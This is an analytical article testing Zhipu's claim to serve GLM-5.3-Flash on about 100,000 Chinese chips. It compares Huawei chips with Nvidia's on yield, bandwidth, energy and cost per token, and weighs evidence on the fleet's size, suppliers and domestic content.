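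According to Epoch AI, the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. That is about half the density of the process that the Taiwanese company TSMC uses for Rubin, which fits 224 million. Both companies will improve, but Epoch AI expects TSMC's twofold lead to persist through 2030.

Density accounts for only a factor of two in the 17-fold gap in arithmetic. Roughly another factor of two comes from size, because Rubin's two processor dies (pieces of silicon) are about 850 square millimetres each, nearly the maximum, while the 950's two are about 400 each. The remaining factor of four has to come from things like circuit design, clock speed and power, where a lack of EUV machines matters less directly, so Huawei could in principle close some of that gap.

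Larger dies would help too, but they are hard to make on a difficult process. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is

share of good dies = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 percent of Huawei's phone chips, at 137 square millimetres, come out working. At the same defect density only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would. By the same formula, about 18 percent of dies the size of the 910C's (665 square millimetres) would work, and about 35 percent of dies the size of the 950's.

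This is probably why Huawei shrank the dies. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. As a result, the newer chip does only about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, down from 1,600 trillion. It supports more number formats and does better at 4 bits, but the drop in 8-bit speed is the best evidence for Alderson's second premise because it has already happened.

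Alderson himself puts more weight on heat. He says older transistors waste more energy, so at some point a chip can't get bigger or faster without overheating. Heat can't be the full explanation, since a Rubin GPU draws about three times as much power as a 910C and Nvidia can cool it.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Alderson thinks the industry would be astonished if China had EUV machines in volume production before then, given that the prototype in Shenzhen hasn't yet produced a working chip. Xu conceded that mainland China's manufacturing processes would lag "for a relatively long time". But Huawei has moved its next chip, the 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027, according to Lockwood. Huawei originally planned for the 960 to double the 950's computing power and bandwidth, which would still leave it far short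 of today's Rubin.

### What more chips can make up

Nobody disputes that enough weak chips can handle the traffic of a few strong ones. Whether they can give one user an equally fast answer is less obvious. More chips add bandwidth, but the roughly 90 exchanges per token that tensor parallelism requires take time too. For a single user of GLM-5.3-Flash at 8 bits, the time per token is roughly

time = 18 GB ÷ (n × b) + 90 × c

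where n is the number of chips, b the bandwidth of each and c the time for one exchange. Xu gives a delay of 2.1 microseconds for Huawei's links between cabinets, and an exchange takes several trips plus some coordination, so 10 microseconds is a reasonable illustration.

Eight 910Cs would then need 1.6 milliseconds per token, including 0.9 milliseconds for exchanges between chips. Using 64 would cut the time only to about 1.0 millisecond, so eight times as many chips would generate the answer just 1.6 times as fast. Eight Rubin GPUs would also take about 1.0 millisecond, but use less than half as much power as the 64 910Cs. The 64 910Cs would be slower in practice, because exchanges among more chips usually take longer.

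So far this supports Alderson. But 1.6 milliseconds per token is more than 600 tokens a second, over ten times what Zhipu's ordinary service delivers. The chips could generate tokens much faster, but large batches slow them down. An operator with weaker chips can still offer fast answers by using smaller batches, but it then gets fewer tokens from each chip and each watt.

Published tests of the larger GLM-5.3 suggest this trade-off can be sharp. A chip that matches a rival's cost per token at one speed can fall far behind at a slightly higher one. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B* found that AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's B300 cost the same per token when each user got 125 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* found that Nvidia was up to five times cheaper at 150 tokens a second, and attributed the gap to the state of AMD's software. The two results may come from different software versions,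 and Huawei's chips may perform differently from AMD's.

The same tests offer some support for Huawei's plan to make up for weak chips by linking very many of them. Nvidia's B300 reached 17,282 tokens a second per chip in eight-chip servers, while chips of the same generation reached 52,305 each in a rack that links 72. Larger groups help because the operator can spread a model's experts over more chips, so each chip holds only a few experts and uses them for many users at once.

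Huawei's current system links 384 chips, and the coming one links up to 8,192. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best at linking chips, but points out that the larger system can't connect every pair of chips at full speed. It also needs more switches and optical parts, which use power and fail more often. Huawei doesn't publish the network figures that would show how well it works, and SemiAnalysis' ranking includes no Huawei chip.

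### How fast Zhipu's service is

Other companies host the same weights, so their speeds can be compared fairly directly with Zhipu's. OpenRouter's page for *GLM-5.3-Flash* lists Zhipu's own service at 47 tokens a second. The median of the other 40 offers is 87 tokens a second, and 31 of them are faster than Zhipu's. Some companies have more than one offer, at different speeds or prices.

| Host | Tokens a second | Price per million output tokens |
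| --- | --- | --- |
| Fireworks, fast version | 157 | $0.75 |
| Together | 135 | $0.50 |
| Baseten | 125 | $0.50 |
| Fireworks | 99 | $0.50 |
| Novita | 48 | $0.28 |
| Zhipu | 47 | $0.50 |
| CoreWeave | 41 | $0.38 |

Alderson was right that Zhipu's service is noticeably slower than those of many Western hosts. Together generates text nearly three times as fast for the same price. Eden AI cited a similar speed for Zhipu, roughly 50 tokens a second, from Artificial Analysis, whose page for GLM-5.3-Flash now shows 52.

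Artificial Analysis also reports 42.7 minutes per task for GLM-5.3-Flash in its index, against a median of 13.8 for comparable models. An earlier copy of the page, *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de GLM-5.3-Flash*, gave 37.8 minutes against 13.3 and stated that the timing came from Zhipu's own service. These figures are weaker evidence about the chips, because they compare different models and GLM-5.3-Flash generates more text than most.

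Even when hosts serve the same weights, it is hard to tell how much of the slowness comes from the chips. CoreWeave, which built its business on renting out Nvidia GPUs, is slower than Zhipu, presumably because it chose larger batches. Some of the fast hosts may also be using lower precision. In OpenRouter's checks on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Zhipu's service scored 88.1 percent and Baseten's about 82 to 83. The gap could be partly chance, but rounding numbers more aggressively would produce this combination of higher speed and lower scores.

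The best counterexample is Zhipu's own FlashX, which Zhipu says runs on the same Chinese chips and generates up to 200 tokens a second. If so, the chips can run faster than every provider of the ordinary model on OpenRouter. But the 200 is a maximum, while OpenRouter's figures are medians. FlashX also costs two and a half times as much as the ordinary version, whereas Fireworks charges one and a half times its normal price for its fast version. Prices are a poor guide to costs, but this difference would fit with speed costing more on weaker chips.

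Zhipu may well have used Nvidia's hardware when it wanted its highest speed. According to Coinlive, it had earlier offered GLM-5.1 to selected business customers at 400 tokens a second, on GPU servers with an "8-card NVL topology". NVL is Nvidia's name for such systems.

### Does a better model help both sides equally?

Alderson says that when a small model replaces a large one, everybody gets the saving and the ratio between Chinese and Western hardware stays "exactly where it was". This is nearly true for decode, because having less data to read from memory speeds up both chips by about the same factor, and Rubin keeps its sevenfold lead in bandwidth over the 910C.

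Nvidia's Rubin leads Huawei's 950DT by a factor of 17 in 8-bit arithmetic but only 5.5 in bandwidth. A model that needs less arithmetic for the same amount of data read would therefore suit Huawei's chip comparatively well. Zhipu's serving software instead does extra arithmetic to save bandwidth. That makes its own chips faster but doesn't reduce Nvidia's lead.

Number formats can also change the ratio. Rubin doubles its arithmetic speed when a model goes from 8 bits to 4. The 910C has no 4-bit arithmetic, so it gains no arithmetic speed, though it would still have less data to read. Rubin does only 250 trillion INT8 operations a second, so a model that relied on INT8 arithmetic would run worse on it than on a 910C, but Nvidia's customers would convert such a model to FP8 or FP4.

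Zhipu's better reply is that improved software could help Chinese chips more, because they currently run further below their limits. Software makes a large difference even on Nvidia's hardware. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same GB300 rack delivered 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. If Huawei's chips usually run with poor software, a model and serving system built for them could narrow the practical performance gap with Nvidia by a factor of two or more. But this would only bring that gap closer to the one in the chips' specifications. To make it any smaller, Zhipu would need better software than Nvidia's customers use.

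### Is the energy per token five times worse?

A Rubin GPU draws more than three times the power of a 910C, so the gap in electricity use is smaller than the tenfold gap per chip. Alderson calculates from the specifications that the gap is two to three times per watt. The table's figures, with 2,000 watts for Rubin, give 2.1 times for bandwidth and 3.3 times for 8-bit arithmetic. His range is therefore roughly right for the 910C, though the power figures are uncertain. If the Nvidia operator uses 4-bit arithmetic, the arithmetic gap per watt grows to 6.6 times.

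The newer prefill chip, the 950PR, does worse per watt. The card with the slower 950PR does 804 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If it draws 600 watts, Rubin does 6.5 times as many operations per watt. The gap may be somewhat smaller, since Huawei says only that the card draws less than 600 watts.

Alderson then raises his estimate to five times per token, a judgement that he says "feels about right". Part of his reasoning is that the 910C has too little memory, which forces small batches. The 910C does have less memory per chip, but it has more per watt. Ten 910Cs draw about 6,000 watts, as do three Rubin GPUs, but the 910Cs have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total and the Rubins have 864. The weights take up 320 gigabytes in either group, so the 910Cs have more room left for conversations. Operators get the full benefit only if they avoid storing duplicate caches, which Zhipu's Layer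 Split is designed to prevent.

His other reasons are better. Ten chips need more links and more coordination than three, and Huawei's software is less mature. The reported drop from 80 percent of an H100 on paper to 60 percent in use would by itself raise an estimate of two to three times to roughly three to four times. Five times is plausible, and for the 950PR it might be generous, but nobody has measured it, and outsiders can't without Zhipu's power figures.

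The answer also depends heavily on which Nvidia chip is used for comparison. Per watt, the 910C roughly matches the H100 on paper, with slightly less compute and slightly more bandwidth. Zhipu compared itself with "mainstream" Nvidia GPUs, and if it meant the H100's generation, its energy use per token could be similar. Alderson's comparison uses the best chip Nvidia sells today.

Alderson says electricity usually makes up 10 to 20 percent of the cost of running a GPU cluster, with chips the main cost. If other costs stayed the same, using five times the electricity would raise the total by 40 to 80 percent, and power would then account for about a third to just over half of the bill. Using two to three times as much would raise the total by 10 to 40 percent. The added cost is a handicap for a company that competes on price to sell tokens abroad, but a company that can't get better chips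 can bear it.

China also has plenty of generating capacity, as Alderson acknowledges, so a power shortage is unlikely to stop an operator like Zhipu from running more chips, though the operator still has to pay for the electricity.

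## How many chips there were and who made them

Zhipu gave different numbers of chips. Its English documentation for *GLM-5.3-Flash* gives "tens of thousands", while the 100,000 that 吕 reported came from the company's statement to Yicai on 27 August. Four days later, Zhipu described "a cluster of over 100,000 domestic chips" in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), filed with the Hong Kong stock exchange.

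Some of the gap may come from translation. Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand (万), so 100,000 is literally "ten ten-thousands", which a hurried translator could turn into "tens of thousands". Chinese reports also use the looser expression 10万级, "on the order of 100,000". 李明明 (2026), who listened to the results call, used it in *智谱业绩会* for the size of Zhipu's deployment. A total of 90,000 chips would fit both "tens of thousands" and 10万级, but not the "over 100,000" in the filing.

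Zhipu may also have been counting different things. The "over 100,000" in the filing describes the company's inference on Chinese chips in general. The part about GLM-5.3-Flash mentions "a domestic chip cluster" without giving a number. So the model may have run on tens of thousands of chips out of more than 100,000. Zhipu's statement to Yicai doesn't rule this out, since 100,000 chips could have handled all of the model's traffic while also serving the company's other models.

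The word "chip" is ambiguous because Huawei's 910C has two processor dies in one package, and software often treats each die as a separate device. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, citing Bloomberg, gives Huawei's plans for the year in both units: about 600,000 of the 910C chips, and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend range. If Zhipu ran 910Cs and counted each die as a device, 100,000 devices would be only 50,000 chips, which is also "tens of thousands". There's no evidence that it did, but a chip count is hard to interpret without a model name.

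The filing deserves the most weight, because Hong Kong law punishes listed companies that mislead investors. Still, the results are unaudited, and the exchange takes no responsibility for their accuracy. Even an audit wouldn't normally involve counting chips for a business review.

The press reports add less than they seem to, because their numbers probably all come from Zhipu or people close to it. The Chinese business publication 晚点LatePost wrote in *智谱推出对标DeepSeek的轻量旗舰模型，由10万国产卡支持* that it had heard the figure was "more than 100,000". A few hours later, 龙 attributed the same figure to Zhipu's technical document, but the document's English version doesn't contain it.

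### One cluster or several

The South China Morning Post described a cluster of 100,000 chips, but SemiAnalysis has pointed out that Zhipu doesn't claim a single cluster in its Chinese text.

The grammar supports SemiAnalysis, because Chinese nouns don't have a plural form. LatePost's phrase 10万张国产芯片集群 can mean one cluster of 100,000 chips, or several clusters with 100,000 chips between them. The summary of the results in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (李佳, 2026) is ambiguous in the same way. The English filing says "a cluster", which on its face means a single cluster, the claim that SemiAnalysis says the Chinese text doesn't make. But whoever wrote the English version had to choose between singular and plural, and may not have given the choice much thought.

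One cluster would be much harder to build, because a fast network has to connect all of its chips. A common design, the fat tree, arranges the network's switches in layers. With three layers of switches that each have k ports, it can connect at most

chips = k³ ÷ 4

at full speed. Switches with 64 ports get to 65,536 chips. To connect 100,000, an operator would need bigger switches, a fourth layer, or a network that slows down when many distant chips exchange data at once. Ten separate clusters of 10,000 avoid the problem.

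Larger clusters also have more frequent breakdowns. If a chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 has a failure about every four hours, and a cluster of 100,000 has one about every 26 minutes. When all the chips work on the same job, each failure can stop the whole job until a person or program replaces the broken part and restarts the job from a saved copy.

Serving a model avoids most of this. Eight or so chips can hold GLM-5.3-Flash, and a failure stops only the group it happens in. Zhipu's separate pools need a network to carry caches from the prefill chips to the decode chips, but a request never has to leave its own site. The filing describes the network as "self-developed" and doesn't give the number of chips it connects.

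The 100,000 chips were more likely spread across several clusters than housed in one. In July, 凤凰网科技's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Zhipu had built or was running several clusters, each with more than 10,000 chips. The 100,000 may be the total across clusters like these, which could be in different cities. That would not weaken Zhipu's claims about serving, but it would mean the total isn't evidence that Zhipu could train a model on all 100,000 chips at once.

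### Whether other facts fit the number

The growth of Zhipu's fleet over the summer makes 100,000 believable. TechNode's *Zhipu's API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026) reported on 12 August, citing LatePost, that the company had switched on more than 50,000 additional Chinese chips to meet demand for inference. If that is right, Zhipu had at least 50,000 chips two weeks before the launch, plus those it was already using. If the "several" clusters of July were five clusters of 10,000 chips each, adding the new 50,000 would bring the total to about 100,000.

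That sum is only suggestive, since the number five was chosen to make it match. The clusters may have been much larger than 10,000 chips, some were probably for training, and some of the 50,000 "new" chips may already have been in one of them in July. LatePost is the source for the 50,000 and for one of the reports of 100,000, so those two figures aren't independent.

Bloomberg's report was mainly about a 1-gigawatt data centre that Zhipu had finished building and started to run in part, using only Chinese chips. TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) says the data centre is for training and developing the company's frontier models, so it may not have served GLM-5.3-Flash at all.

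If it did, there was plenty of power. At 600 watts each, roughly what a Huawei 910C draws, 100,000 chips need 60 megawatts. Doubling that to allow generously for the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling gives 120 megawatts, about an eighth of what the site can supply.

This shows that electricity was no obstacle, but not how many chips were installed, because a gigawatt is the capacity of the site. On the same assumptions, the full site would have room for about 830,000 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* reports that Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips to all its customers last year, and that China can build data centers much faster than it can make the chips to fill them.

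### Did Zhipu buy the chips?

Zhipu's accounts suggest that it didn't own 100,000 chips by the end of June 2026. Its capital expenditure for the first half of the year was 390.6 million yuan, and it attributes the increase in this spending mainly to buying a company with a lot of property, for up to 360.5 million yuan. Even the whole 390.6 million would be only 3,900 yuan (about $580) per chip for 100,000 chips. Zhipu also reported no outstanding capital commitments, which normally means that it hadn't signed for any big purchases it had yet to pay for.

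The same figures make it hard to see how Zhipu could have paid for a 1-gigawatt data centre, which costs billions of dollars. A partner presumably put up most of the money, and "Zhipu's data centre" may be a site that Zhipu rents.

Zhipu seems more likely to have rented at least most of the chips than to have bought them. It gives "computing service fees", which a company pays to use somebody else's chips, as the main reason for its rising cost of sales. It could have bought chips with the money it raised in July by selling new shares, which 李佳 puts at about HK$31.4 billion, or roughly $4 billion. That would cover 100,000 chips at up to $40,000 each, but a few weeks is very little time to order, receive and install tens of thousands of chips.

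Zhipu's costs provide another rough check on the number of chips. Its entire cost of sales for the half-year was 702 million yuan. If all of that had gone on renting 100,000 chips to serve customers throughout those six months, Zhipu would have paid at most 1.6 yuan (24 US cents) per chip per hour, which looks too low for a modern AI chip. So the fleet that served customers was probably much smaller for most of the half-year and then grew quickly, which agrees with LatePost's report of 50,000 new chips. The accounts only run to the end of June, so the fleet's size in late August can't be estimated from them.

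### How many chips did the traffic need?

Over six days, 62 trillion tokens come to about 120 million tokens a second, or 1,200 a second for each of 100,000 chips. (OpenRouter's lower count of 23.2 trillion would give about 450 a second per chip.)

Most of the 1,200 tokens a second per chip were probably prompt text, and much of that text may have come from a cache. If the ratio of prompt to output tokens was 79 to 1, as in Artificial Analysis' tests, each chip would have generated only about 15 tokens a second, compared with the perhaps 50 a second that a single user gets.

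The table gives a rough estimate of how many chips it would take just to read the prompts. The estimate assumes 36 billion operations per token and chips that reach 30 percent of their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic.

| Share of prompt text already cached | Hygon K100 AI cards needed | Huawei 910C chips needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72,000 | 18,000 |
| 90 percent | 7,200 | 1,800 |

Writing the answers takes more chips. At 15 tokens a second each, the 100,000 chips together wrote 1.5 million tokens a second. That is about 32,000 answers at a time if each user got 47 tokens a second, the speed Zhipu's service now delivers. In the earlier example, a group of four 96-gigabyte chips had room for 25 to 101 long conversations, depending on how the chips shared the cache. With that many conversations per group, 32,000 would fit on about 1,300 to 5,100 chips, though slower chips would have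 to serve fewer users per group to keep up the speed.

These estimates depend heavily on the mix of traffic. With one output token for every ten input tokens, the chips would have had to generate about seven times as many output tokens. The estimates also cover only average traffic, while a real service needs spare chips for busy hours and breakdowns. The table leaves out the extra arithmetic that attention requires for long prompts. Zhipu's use of 8-bit arithmetic, however, would lower the estimates.

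So 100,000 chips would have been enough even in the table's worst case, with weak chips and no cache. The traffic is therefore consistent with that number but doesn't confirm it, because a tenth as many good chips might have handled the average load with a cache that worked well.

Zhipu may have wanted a large reserve. OpenCode had announced capacity for 100 trillion tokens a day, nearly ten times the actual traffic. Serving that many tokens would take about 700,000 K100 AI cards without caching, or about 70,000 with 90 percent of the prompts cached, not counting the chips needed to generate the answers. The announced capacity was therefore possible with 100,000 chips of that kind, provided that most of the input was repeated text. Another possible explanation is that many of the chips were running Zhipu's other models. Idle chips would have raised the cost per token, because somebody still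 had to pay for them.

### Huawei, Moore Threads and Hygon

LatePost wrote that the chips may have come from Huawei, Moore Threads and Hygon, and that Zhipu hadn't commented. Some reports dropped the "may". 快科技's *10万国产卡支持！智谱发布轻量级旗舰模型对标DeepSeek* (2026), published the same night, cites "industry information" as showing the same three companies "and others". The two articles probably share a source, so the second adds little support to the first. 快科技 also reports that the cluster works with hardware from several Chinese makers.

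Compatibility doesn't much narrow down who made the chips. In its technical report on GLM-5, Zhipu listed seven Chinese platforms to which it had adapted that model: Huawei's Ascend, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. The state-run site China.org.cn went further, saying in *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026) that GLM-5.3-Flash can run on every Chinese AI chip. The GLM-5 list includes all three names LatePost gave, plus four others. Adapting a model to a chip also takes only a few servers and some engineers, and chip vendors like to announce it whether or not anybody places an order.

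**Huawei** is the most plausible of the three. It is China's biggest vendor of AI chips, and 100,000 chips would be about an eighth of what it shipped last year. Zhipu also had experience with its hardware. Invezz's *China's Zhipu trains AI image model on Huawei Ascend chips amid sanctions* (2026) reported in January that Zhipu had trained an image model on Huawei's chips. In March, chief executive Zhang Peng said that Zhipu was speeding up its use of Chinese chips because demand had risen so much since February, according to Reuters' *Zhipu Accelerates Pivot to Chinese Chips Amid that Nation's AI Boom* (2026). A company that needed more chips quickly would naturally turn to the vendor with the most to sell.

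Zhipu describes its chips as short of both memory capacity and bandwidth, which doesn't fit Huawei's 910C very well. The 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, more than Nvidia's H100, and nearly as much bandwidth. Hygon's K100 AI fits the description much better, with half the 910C's capacity and less than a third of its bandwidth. So does Huawei's older 910B, which has 64 gigabytes. The newer 950PR is short of bandwidth but not capacity. This evidence only slightly favours the weaker chips, because it is an inference from one sentence in Zhipu's documentation, and a million-token context can make almost any chip look short of memory.

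**Moore Threads** has well-documented links to the GLM models, including its prefill test with GLM-5.2. DoNews' *智谱* reports that the company's S5000 was the first chip to run GLM-5, in February, using FP8.

Moore Threads is too small to have supplied most of the fleet. Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026) reports that the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 was 1.736 billion yuan. If all of that had come from selling Zhipu 100,000 chips, each would have cost only about 17,400 yuan, or $2,600. At an assumed price of 100,000 yuan per chip, the same revenue would pay for about 17,000 chips across all its customers. Chips sold before January or after June could add to that, but Moore Threads was most likely a minor supplier, if it was one at all.

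The evidence for **Hygon** is thin. It consists of LatePost's report, the GLM-5 list and the fact that Hygon's cards loosely fit Zhipu's complaints about memory. K100 AI cards can run DeepSeek V4 Flash at a usable speed, so they could have served GLM-5.3-Flash, but no public evidence links Zhipu to a large order for them.

LatePost's list may also be incomplete. Cambricon, for example, planned to more than triple its AI chip production in 2026, according to Invezz, and would have had chips to sell.

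### Signs of a mixed fleet

Zhipu's mixture of INT8, FP8 and BF16 in the cache is weak evidence that it used several kinds of chip. The 910C supports INT8 but not FP8, while the S5000 and Huawei's 950 series support FP8. A company with several kinds of chip might use FP8 on the chips that support it and INT8 on the others, which would produce a mixture like Zhipu's.

This too is an inference, and there are other explanations. A fleet of only 950PRs could use both formats, depending on how much precision each part of the cache needs. Chips can also store numbers in a format that their arithmetic units don't support and convert them before use. And Zhipu mentions techniques "tailored to the underlying architecture", in the singular, which sounds more like one kind of chip than three.

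Renting would make a mixed fleet more likely. Each type of chip needs its own kernels, so a company that buys chips has good reason to stick to one or two types, but one that rents 50,000 in a hurry has to take what the data centres have. The purchase of XCore Sigma would make sense for a company in this position.

Zhipu also seems to have kept some Nvidia hardware. The Information reported in July that the company was using Huawei's chips, other Chinese chips and some of Nvidia's. The filing is consistent with this, since it calls domestic chips "a primary inference compute resource", which allows for others. The claim that Chinese chips carried all the traffic applies only to GLM-5.3-Flash.

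Zhipu may eventually want a chip of its own. The Standard's *Zhipu AI explores custom chips tailored for its GLM models* (2026), citing The Information, reported early talks with Chinese chip designers about a processor for the GLM models. Demand was part of the reason, as daily token use had risen by as much as 27 times in the first week after the launch of GLM-5.2. Designing a chip and getting it into production usually takes a couple of years, so early talks in July can't have produced any of the chips in the August fleet. The talks suggest that Zhipu doesn't consider the chips on the market ideal for its models.

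A listing in Shanghai could bring firmer information about Zhipu's suppliers. In June the company proposed issuing up to 38.8 million shares on the city's STAR Market, according to DoNews, and companies that list there normally have to name their largest suppliers. Five suppliers accounted for 52 percent of Zhipu's purchasing in 2025. If Zhipu rents its chips, however, the list may name cloud companies rather than the makers of the chips.

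### What makes a chip "domestic"

The parts of a Chinese vendor's chip can come from different places. One company designs the processor, another usually manufactures the die, and a third supplies the memory. Mounting the die and the memory stacks close together in one package is then a separate, difficult step.

Huawei designed the 910C, and SMIC makes dies for it in China. But when the research firm TechInsights took several of these chips apart in 2025, it found dies from TSMC in Taiwan and high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Export controls now bar Huawei from buying such parts, so it has been using stock bought before the rules tightened or through intermediaries.

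The newer 950 series should have more Chinese content than the 910C. It depends much more on SMIC, and Huawei has said that it designed the memory itself. A fleet of 950PRs would therefore be better evidence of what China can make than a fleet of 910Cs, even if both served the same number of tokens.

The design isn't always purely Chinese either. Hygon based its first server processors on designs licensed from the American company AMD. Those were general-purpose processors rather than AI chips, but they show that a Chinese brand can depend on foreign technology even when no foreign factory is involved.

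Without the chips' model names, nobody outside Zhipu and its suppliers can tell which kind of fleet this was. Every request could have run on chips from Chinese vendors, as Zhipu says, while a large share of the dies and memory came from Taiwan and South Korea. In that case, the service would show that Chinese companies can design usable AI chips and write good software for them, but not that China could make another 100,000 without foreign parts.

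## Whether a token costs no more than on Nvidia hardware

In its *GLM-5.3-Flash* documentation, Zhipu calls both its hardware efficiency and its cost per token "comparable" to those of "mainstream" Nvidia GPUs. Hardware efficiency usually means how much of a chip's rated speed the software achieves, so a slow chip can be as efficient as a fast one. An operator therefore needs the cost per token to judge whether the Chinese chips are as good a buy.

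Zhipu doesn't give the details needed to turn its cost claim into a number: which Nvidia chip it means, what that chip costs to buy, what software runs on the Nvidia and Chinese chips, what kind of requests users send, how quickly each user gets an answer, and how much of the time the chips are busy. Most of these can change the result by a factor of two or more, and "comparable" is itself imprecise.

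### The cost formula

An operator's cost per token is what it spends on a chip in an hour, divided by the tokens the chip processes in that hour:

cost per million tokens = (h + p) ÷ (0.0036 × r × u)

Here h is the hourly hardware cost, which is the purchase price of the chip and its share of the server and network, spread over the chip's working life. p is the hourly cost of power and operation, r is the number of tokens per second when the chip is busy, and u is the share of the time it is busy. The factor 0.0036 converts tokens per second into millions of tokens per hour.

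This example compares Huawei's 910C with Nvidia's H100. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts the total cost of an H100 at $1.17 an hour for a large American cloud company that owns its chips. The 910C reportedly reaches 60 percent of an H100's inference performance. The other figures in the example are assumptions.

| | Nvidia H100 | Huawei 910C |
| --- | --- | --- |
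| Tokens per second when busy | 1,000 (assumed) | 600 (60 percent of the H100) |
| Share of time busy | 50 percent (assumed) | 50 percent (assumed) |
| Power and operation per hour | $0.30 (assumed) | $0.25 (assumed) |
| Working life | 4 years (assumed) | 4 years (assumed) |
| Total cost per hour | $1.17 (SemiAnalysis) | $0.70 at most, for parity |

The H100 processes 1.8 million tokens an hour at a cost of $0.65 per million. The 910C processes 1.08 million an hour, so its tokens cost no more than the H100's if the operator spends at most $0.70 an hour on it. Power and operation take $0.25 of that, which leaves $0.45 for hardware, or about $16,000 over four years without interest. On the same assumptions, the H100's hardware costs about $30,000.

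So a chip that is 60 percent as fast reaches parity at about half the price, and above that it loses. The price has to fall further than the speed because the slower chip needs nearly as much electricity, space and repair per hour as the faster one. (The 1,000 tokens a second doesn't affect this break-even price, since only the ratio between the chips' speeds matters.)

### Which Nvidia chip, and who is buying it

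The speed gap is wider against Nvidia's newer chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that one GB300 has 2.9 to 3.3 times the inference throughput of Huawei's 950DT. The figure is modeled rather than measured, but it is close to what DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in a leaked talk, that four Huawei chips equal one of Nvidia's.

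The next table applies the formula to several comparisons, again using $0.25 an hour as the cost of running the Chinese chip. A GB300 costs $2.31 an hour in total, according to SemiAnalysis.

| Nvidia chip in the comparison | Speed of the Chinese chip relative to it | Highest purchase price at which the Chinese chip reaches parity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 at US cost | 60 percent | $16,000 |
| H100 at twice the hardware price | 60 percent | $34,000 |
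| GB300 at US cost | 33 percent | $18,000 |
| GB300 at US cost | 20 percent | $7,000 |
| GB300 at US cost | 10 percent | none |

In the last row, the Chinese chip would be more expensive to use than the GB300 even if the hardware were free, because power and operation alone would cost more per token than the GB300's total. SemiAnalysis found a similar case with an American chip, AMD's MI355X. Running GLM-5.3 at 150 tokens a second per user, it would have cost more per token than Nvidia's chips even with free hardware.

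The doubled H100 price represents the price of a chip that was smuggled or bought through intermediaries. Such chips have no reliable public prices, so the factor of two is only an illustration. A Chinese company that has to pay twice the American price for an H100 can pay about twice as much for a 910C as an American buyer could, and still match the H100's cost per token.

"Mainstream" could also mean a weakened chip such as the H20, which Nvidia made for China to comply with export limits. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly faster memory. On paper, a 910C does about five times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H20 and reads its memory about 80 percent as fast. If Zhipu compared its chips with H20s, equal cost per token would be easy to believe, but we could infer little from it about how they compare with Nvidia's best products.

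*智谱高管：算力瓶颈缓解，ARR指引上调至30亿美元* (吕, 2026) reports that on an investor call on 16 September, Zhipu's management gave the example of spending 30 billion yuan to build 100,000 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second). That suggests a cost of 300,000 yuan, or about $45,000, per petaflop. If management meant 16-bit arithmetic, the usual convention in China, the capacity of one 910C would cost about $36,000.

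At that price, a million tokens on the 910C would cost $1.18 in the example, about 80 percent more than the $0.65 they cost on the H100 at American prices. If the H100 hardware cost twice as much, its figure would rise to $1.13, nearly the same as the 910C's. The claim could therefore be true for a buyer in Beijing but not for one in Virginia. This doesn't show that Zhipu reached parity, because management didn't name the chips in its example and the 30 billion yuan may include buildings.

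### Cached text and response speed

The kind of request can change the cost per token more than the choice of chip does. *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reproduces figures that DeepSeek published in December for its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's 950DT. During prefill at full load, each card processed 26,030 tokens a second excluding text already in the cache, and 929,600 including it.

Both figures describe the same card doing the same work. The cache supplied 97.2 percent of the input, so for every token the card fully processed, about 35 more came from the cache and needed very little processing. A company that counts cached tokens can report a cost per input token about 36 times lower than one that leaves them out. Zhipu hasn't said whether it counted them, or whether it used the same method for the Nvidia chips.

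Response speed matters too, because fast answers require smaller batches. SemiAnalysis gives these costs for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model much larger than GLM-5.3-Flash, on Nvidia's GB200 and AMD's MI355X:

| Tokens per second for each user | GB200, cost per million tokens | MI355X, cost per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 59 | $0.010 | $0.054 |
| 79 | $0.067 | $0.092 |
| 98 | $0.120 | $0.127 |

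At the slowest speed, a token costs more than five times as much on AMD's chip as on Nvidia's, but at the fastest the costs are almost equal. With GLM-5.3, the gap grew with speed instead, with AMD's cost close to Nvidia's at 125 tokens a second and far higher at 150. A cost ratio measured at one speed may therefore not hold at another. The table may also overstate the GB200's advantage, since SemiAnalysis warns that when prefill and decode run on separate chips, its method divides the cost by only one of the two groups.

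Zhipu's ordinary service generates about 47 tokens a second per user. Even if a token costs no more than on Nvidia hardware at that speed, it might cost more at the 125 or more tokens a second that some other hosts of the model offer.

### What Zhipu charges

Zhipu charges $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash. It relied on a launch discount when it put the model's price at about a fortieth of Claude Opus 4.8's and its cost per task on the Artificial Analysis index at $0.045.

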